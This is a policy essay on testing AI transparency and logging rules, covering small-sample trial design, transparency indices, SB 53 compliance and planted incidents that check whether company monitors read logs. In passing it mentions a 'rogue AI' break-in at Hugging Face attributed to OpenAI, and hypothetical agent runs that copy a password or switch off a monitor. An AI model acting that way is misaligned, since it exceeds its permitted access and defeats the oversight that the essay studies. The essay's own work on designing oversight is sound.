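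Defenders of logging can answer that enforcement often comes years after the event and depends on evidence that somebody kept. Because logs exist, California can sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack with a much better chance of establishing the facts. This is a good answer when a court or regulator can obtain the records, but it doesn't help if a company can delete them first or if the harm is too large for a lawsuit to put right. The critics' argument is mainly a reason to distrust companies' claims about their logs. A rule could partly address that distrust by requiring any company that cites logging as a safeguard to say how much of the log somebody reviewed and what they found.

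A more basic objection is that AI regulators can learn almost nothing from police cameras. The trials produced conflicting results even though they tested similar devices on people doing similar work. An AI company differs from a patrol officer in nearly every respect, and no police department risks a catastrophe on the scale that people fear from AI. Financial audits and securities rules may be closer comparisons. Policymakers who start from cameras might also focus on what is easy to record and neglect the important question of whether a company should build a particular model at all.

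Nobody can use the camera trials to predict how much logging will reduce AI incidents. But the disagreement between trials is a useful warning against buying a recording system and assuming it will work. The design choices also draw on evidence from audits and securities regulation, so they would still have support without the camera studies.

The objection also weakens the case for pessimism. Police departments' failure to act on footage does not prove that a well-funded regulator watching five or six companies would fail in the same way. Critics can fairly respond that a company asking the public to trust its logs should have to show that they work, and that a weak analogy does not help it do so.

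The value of logs as evidence is enough to justify requiring companies to keep them, because storage is cheap and lost information may be impossible to replace. A company that wants permission to run a more dangerous model because it keeps logs should also have to show that someone reads them quickly and has the power to stop the model.

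## How a transparency rule for AI developers could be tested

In Washington, researchers randomly assigned 2,224 police officers to wear cameras or not. A government testing a logging rule the same way would have to randomise AI companies, and only about six are at the frontier.

### Too few companies for an ordinary trial

Suppose a regulator randomly picks three of six companies to follow a new logging rule for a year, then ranks all six by their conduct. If the rule makes no difference, any three companies are equally likely to take the top three places, and there are 20 such groups:

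6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

At best, the three companies under the rule take the top three places. That would happen by chance one time in 20, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the rule does nothing) cannot be lower than 0.05. This just meets the usual standard, but only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the rule makes conduct worse. A two-sided test doubles the minimum to 0.10.

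| Companies | Number under the rule | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

A trial of six companies would also miss most real benefits. Suppose the rule improves conduct by one standard deviation, roughly how far companies typically are from the average without it. If their scores follow a bell curve, the three companies under the rule would take the top three places only about a quarter of the time. Pairing similar companies first, as Yokum and colleagues did with officers in most of Washington's districts, would cut the possible assignments to eight and raise the smallest possible p-value to 0.125.

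Serious harm is the most important outcome, but it is usually too rare to measure by counting incidents. If each deployment of a new model has a probability *p* of causing a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in 60 deployments is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The usual shortcut is the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n* after *n* deployments without an event. Sixty deployments without a serious incident are therefore consistent with a true rate as high as one in 20. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deployments without a serious incident.

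If investigators notice only half of all incidents, the upper limit after 60 deployments doubles to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that deployments are independent, although the same mistake can affect many of them. Showing that a rule reduced the rate takes far more data. Reliably detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 deployments under the rule and 900 without it.

### What existing studies can show

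Most studies of AI transparency score what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The rise and later fall in those averages are hard to interpret because the method changed each time. The researchers used only public information in 2023 and asked companies to submit reports in 2024. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators, scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and gathered the information themselves for six companies. Some details are more informative than the averages. In 2024, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which suggests that asking them directly works.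 A year later, AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions it had reported before, and the new indicators cannot explain that. The researchers could learn more by using one fixed set of indicators to rescore the six companies that appear in all three editions.

Even then, the index would measure disclosure, not whether anyone behaved more safely. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two an "impact gap". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has a similar problem. It scored 16 companies on their public behaviour and found an average of 53%. Eleven scored zero for protecting their model weights, but a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also score zero.

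*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test of California's SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has required a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version with a justification. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frameworks to see how many important changes a reader could identify from the company's account of the revision. By a strict standard, companies failed to identify 60% of these changes in their accounts before the law took effect and 67% afterwards.

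This is only weak evidence that the law failed, because it compares three revisions with five, and Zhu makes no causal claim. Only two companies appear in both groups, and they moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu's comparison of narrative accounts of revisions with itemised ones also relies on a small sample. There are only 56 ways to label three of eight revisions "narrative", and the gap of eight percentage points could have arisen by chance (p = 0.13).

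Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps the promises in its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company would meet California's law and the EU code. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such ratings for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to tests under a different framework. The watchdog replied that those tests do not cover loss of control, one of the four categories. A check like this can find a missing document, but it cannot show what OpenAI would have done without the law.

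A missing document does not always show that a company broke the law. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish an annual bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted one. Researchers could not tell whether the other 373 had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. Similarly, a company in California that files no incident report may have had no incidents, missed them, or decided that none met the legal definition. A regulator could require companies that file no reports to state every quarter that they found no reportable incidents, and to describe how they searched.

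CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the state laws that passed mostly mirror what the industry was already doing, so even a better study of SB 53 might find little change. That result would be weak evidence of how stricter rules would perform.

### Randomising inside companies

A regulator can avoid most of the small-number problem by randomising something each company has hundreds of, such as decisions to give AI agents new access. Suppose a company makes 400 of these decisions a year. An auditor picks 200 at random and tells the people responsible, before they decide, that somebody will review the decision. Afterwards the auditor examines all 400. If 75% of the decisions announced for review have test evidence attached and 60% of the others do, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24 points.

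Staff have to be warned of an audit before they make a decision, as in the Indonesian road audits, because an audit chosen afterwards cannot change the conduct it measures. The main flaw in this trial is that the same manager may approve decisions in both groups and become more careful about all of them. Randomising whole teams would reduce this spillover, but 400 decisions made by 20 teams provide much less information than 400 independent ones. The trial also tests only the effect of extra review at a company that already keeps records.

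Regulators have limited staff, so they also need to know how much auditing is enough. They could randomly assign teams a 5%, 25% or 100% chance of an audit and compare the results. However, a team with a 5% chance might go years without an audit and start acting as if it will never be audited. Managers might also move awkward work to lightly audited teams. Regulators should audit all of the most dangerous uses instead of including them in the experiment.

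A regulator could also randomise companies repeatedly, for example by picking three of six for intensive audits every quarter for two years. There would be 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible schedules, so the smallest possible p-value would no longer be a practical limit. This works only for measures whose effects fade quickly. If a company built a better logging system for one quarter, it would probably keep it in the next, even if it was no longer being intensively audited.

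São Paulo's precincts started using body cameras on different dates, which helped researchers study them, and AI laws also take effect at different times. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws. But these laws mostly cover the same companies, whereas São Paulo's precincts had different officers. When OpenAI writes one framework to satisfy both California and the EU, neither place can serve as a comparison for the other.

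One state could instead bring six companies under a new duty one at a time, in random order. There are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001. If one company started every two months, the last would start ten months after the first. That delay might be acceptable for a new reporting format but is hard to defend for an important safeguard. Companies near the end of the queue would also probably start preparing early.

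### Planting incidents to see who notices

Planted incidents are the most practical way to test whether anyone reads the logs. An outside tester could add 40 invented runs to a company's logs, spread randomly across times and teams, in which an agent copies a password or switches off a monitor. The tester would know when each one happened and could record whether the software flagged it, whether a person looked at it, and how long the company took to prepare a report. If the company finds 30 of the 40, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%.

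State auditors used a simple version of this in New York City to check enforcement of the hiring law. They made test calls, and 75% of the complaints did not reach the responsible city agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Counting real complaints could not have revealed this, because there can be very few of them whether the complaints line is broken or everyone obeys the law.

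Planted incidents test only the kinds of misconduct the tester thought of, and an invented log entry may be easier or harder to spot than a real one. Staff who know about the tests might also dismiss a real emergency as a drill. To prevent this, the tester could give the regulator a sealed list of the planted cases in advance, and the company could be required to treat every case as real until the regulator says otherwise. The tester should also permanently label the invented entries after the test, or later investigators could mistake them for evidence.

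### What to measure and who should measure it

Four outcomes are common enough to study and hard for a company to improve without doing something useful:

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to report | Record when the event happened, when staff discovered it and when they reported it | Leaves out incidents that nobody discovers, unless the tester planted them |
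| Share of approvals with evidence attached | An auditor reads a random sample | Staff can attach irrelevant files |
| Gaps in logs | Compare logs with computing records | One gap during sensitive work can matter more than 100 brief faults |
| Disagreement between company and outside reviewers | Both judge the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts | Easy cases can hide disagreement about hard ones |

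The last measure can mislead because two reviewers can agree often by chance. If each clears 95% of cases at random, they will agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Zhu's study had a similar problem. When AI models rechecked its disputed cases, they agreed with the existing codes 93% of the time on whether a change was important, but agreement was only 0.43 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator should therefore report separately how often outsiders found a serious problem in cases the company had cleared.

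Test results can depend on who does the measuring. In New York City, the agency that enforces the hiring law reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide.

Independent researchers cannot easily do the work from public records in California, because the text of SB 53 on CounselStack exempts incident reports and quarterly risk summaries from public-records requests. The state would have to give researchers confidential access or publish the figures itself. It may soon have more qualified people to choose from, because new state laws provide for independent organisations to verify AI safety and for a registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

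Software could help protect trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI model could screen a company's code and experiment logs and pass on only findings about compliance. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the model had access to all the code and logs and that nobody had manipulated it.

Whoever measures the outcomes should publish an analysis plan in advance and have two teams analyse the data, as in the Washington trial. With so few companies and so many outcomes to choose from, it would be easy to find one that makes any rule look good.

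### When reported incidents rise

A successful rule could make the number of reported incidents go up. The police trials had this problem with force that officers reported themselves, and planted incidents offer a way to correct for it:

actual incidents ≈ reported incidents / share of planted incidents reported

Suppose a company reports 20 incidents one year and 36 the next, while the share of planted incidents it reports rises from 40% to 80%. The estimated number of actual incidents then falls from 50 to 45. With only 40 planted incidents a year, these estimates are too rough to show that actual incidents fell, but the 80% rise in reports would not be good evidence that the company had become more dangerous.

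A company that keeps its old logs can also run this year's search software on last year's records. If the software finds just as many incidents per million runs in the old logs, better searching probably explains the rise in reported incidents. Incidents that outsiders discover first are another check, because they depend less on how hard the company looks. If those are increasing too, it is more likely that incidents have become more common.

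A real increase in incidents would not prove that the rule had failed either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, predicts that incidents will become more frequent as AI improves. A rule might prevent many incidents while the total still grows, so a test needs to compare teams or companies under the rule with others not under it during the same months.

The legal definition of an incident can also change the count. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so the official count could have missed the best-known incident of the year. In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations to expand incident reporting. If the state adopts them, the count will probably jump even if companies' conduct stays the same. For the first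 year or two, the state should publish incident counts under both the old and new definitions.
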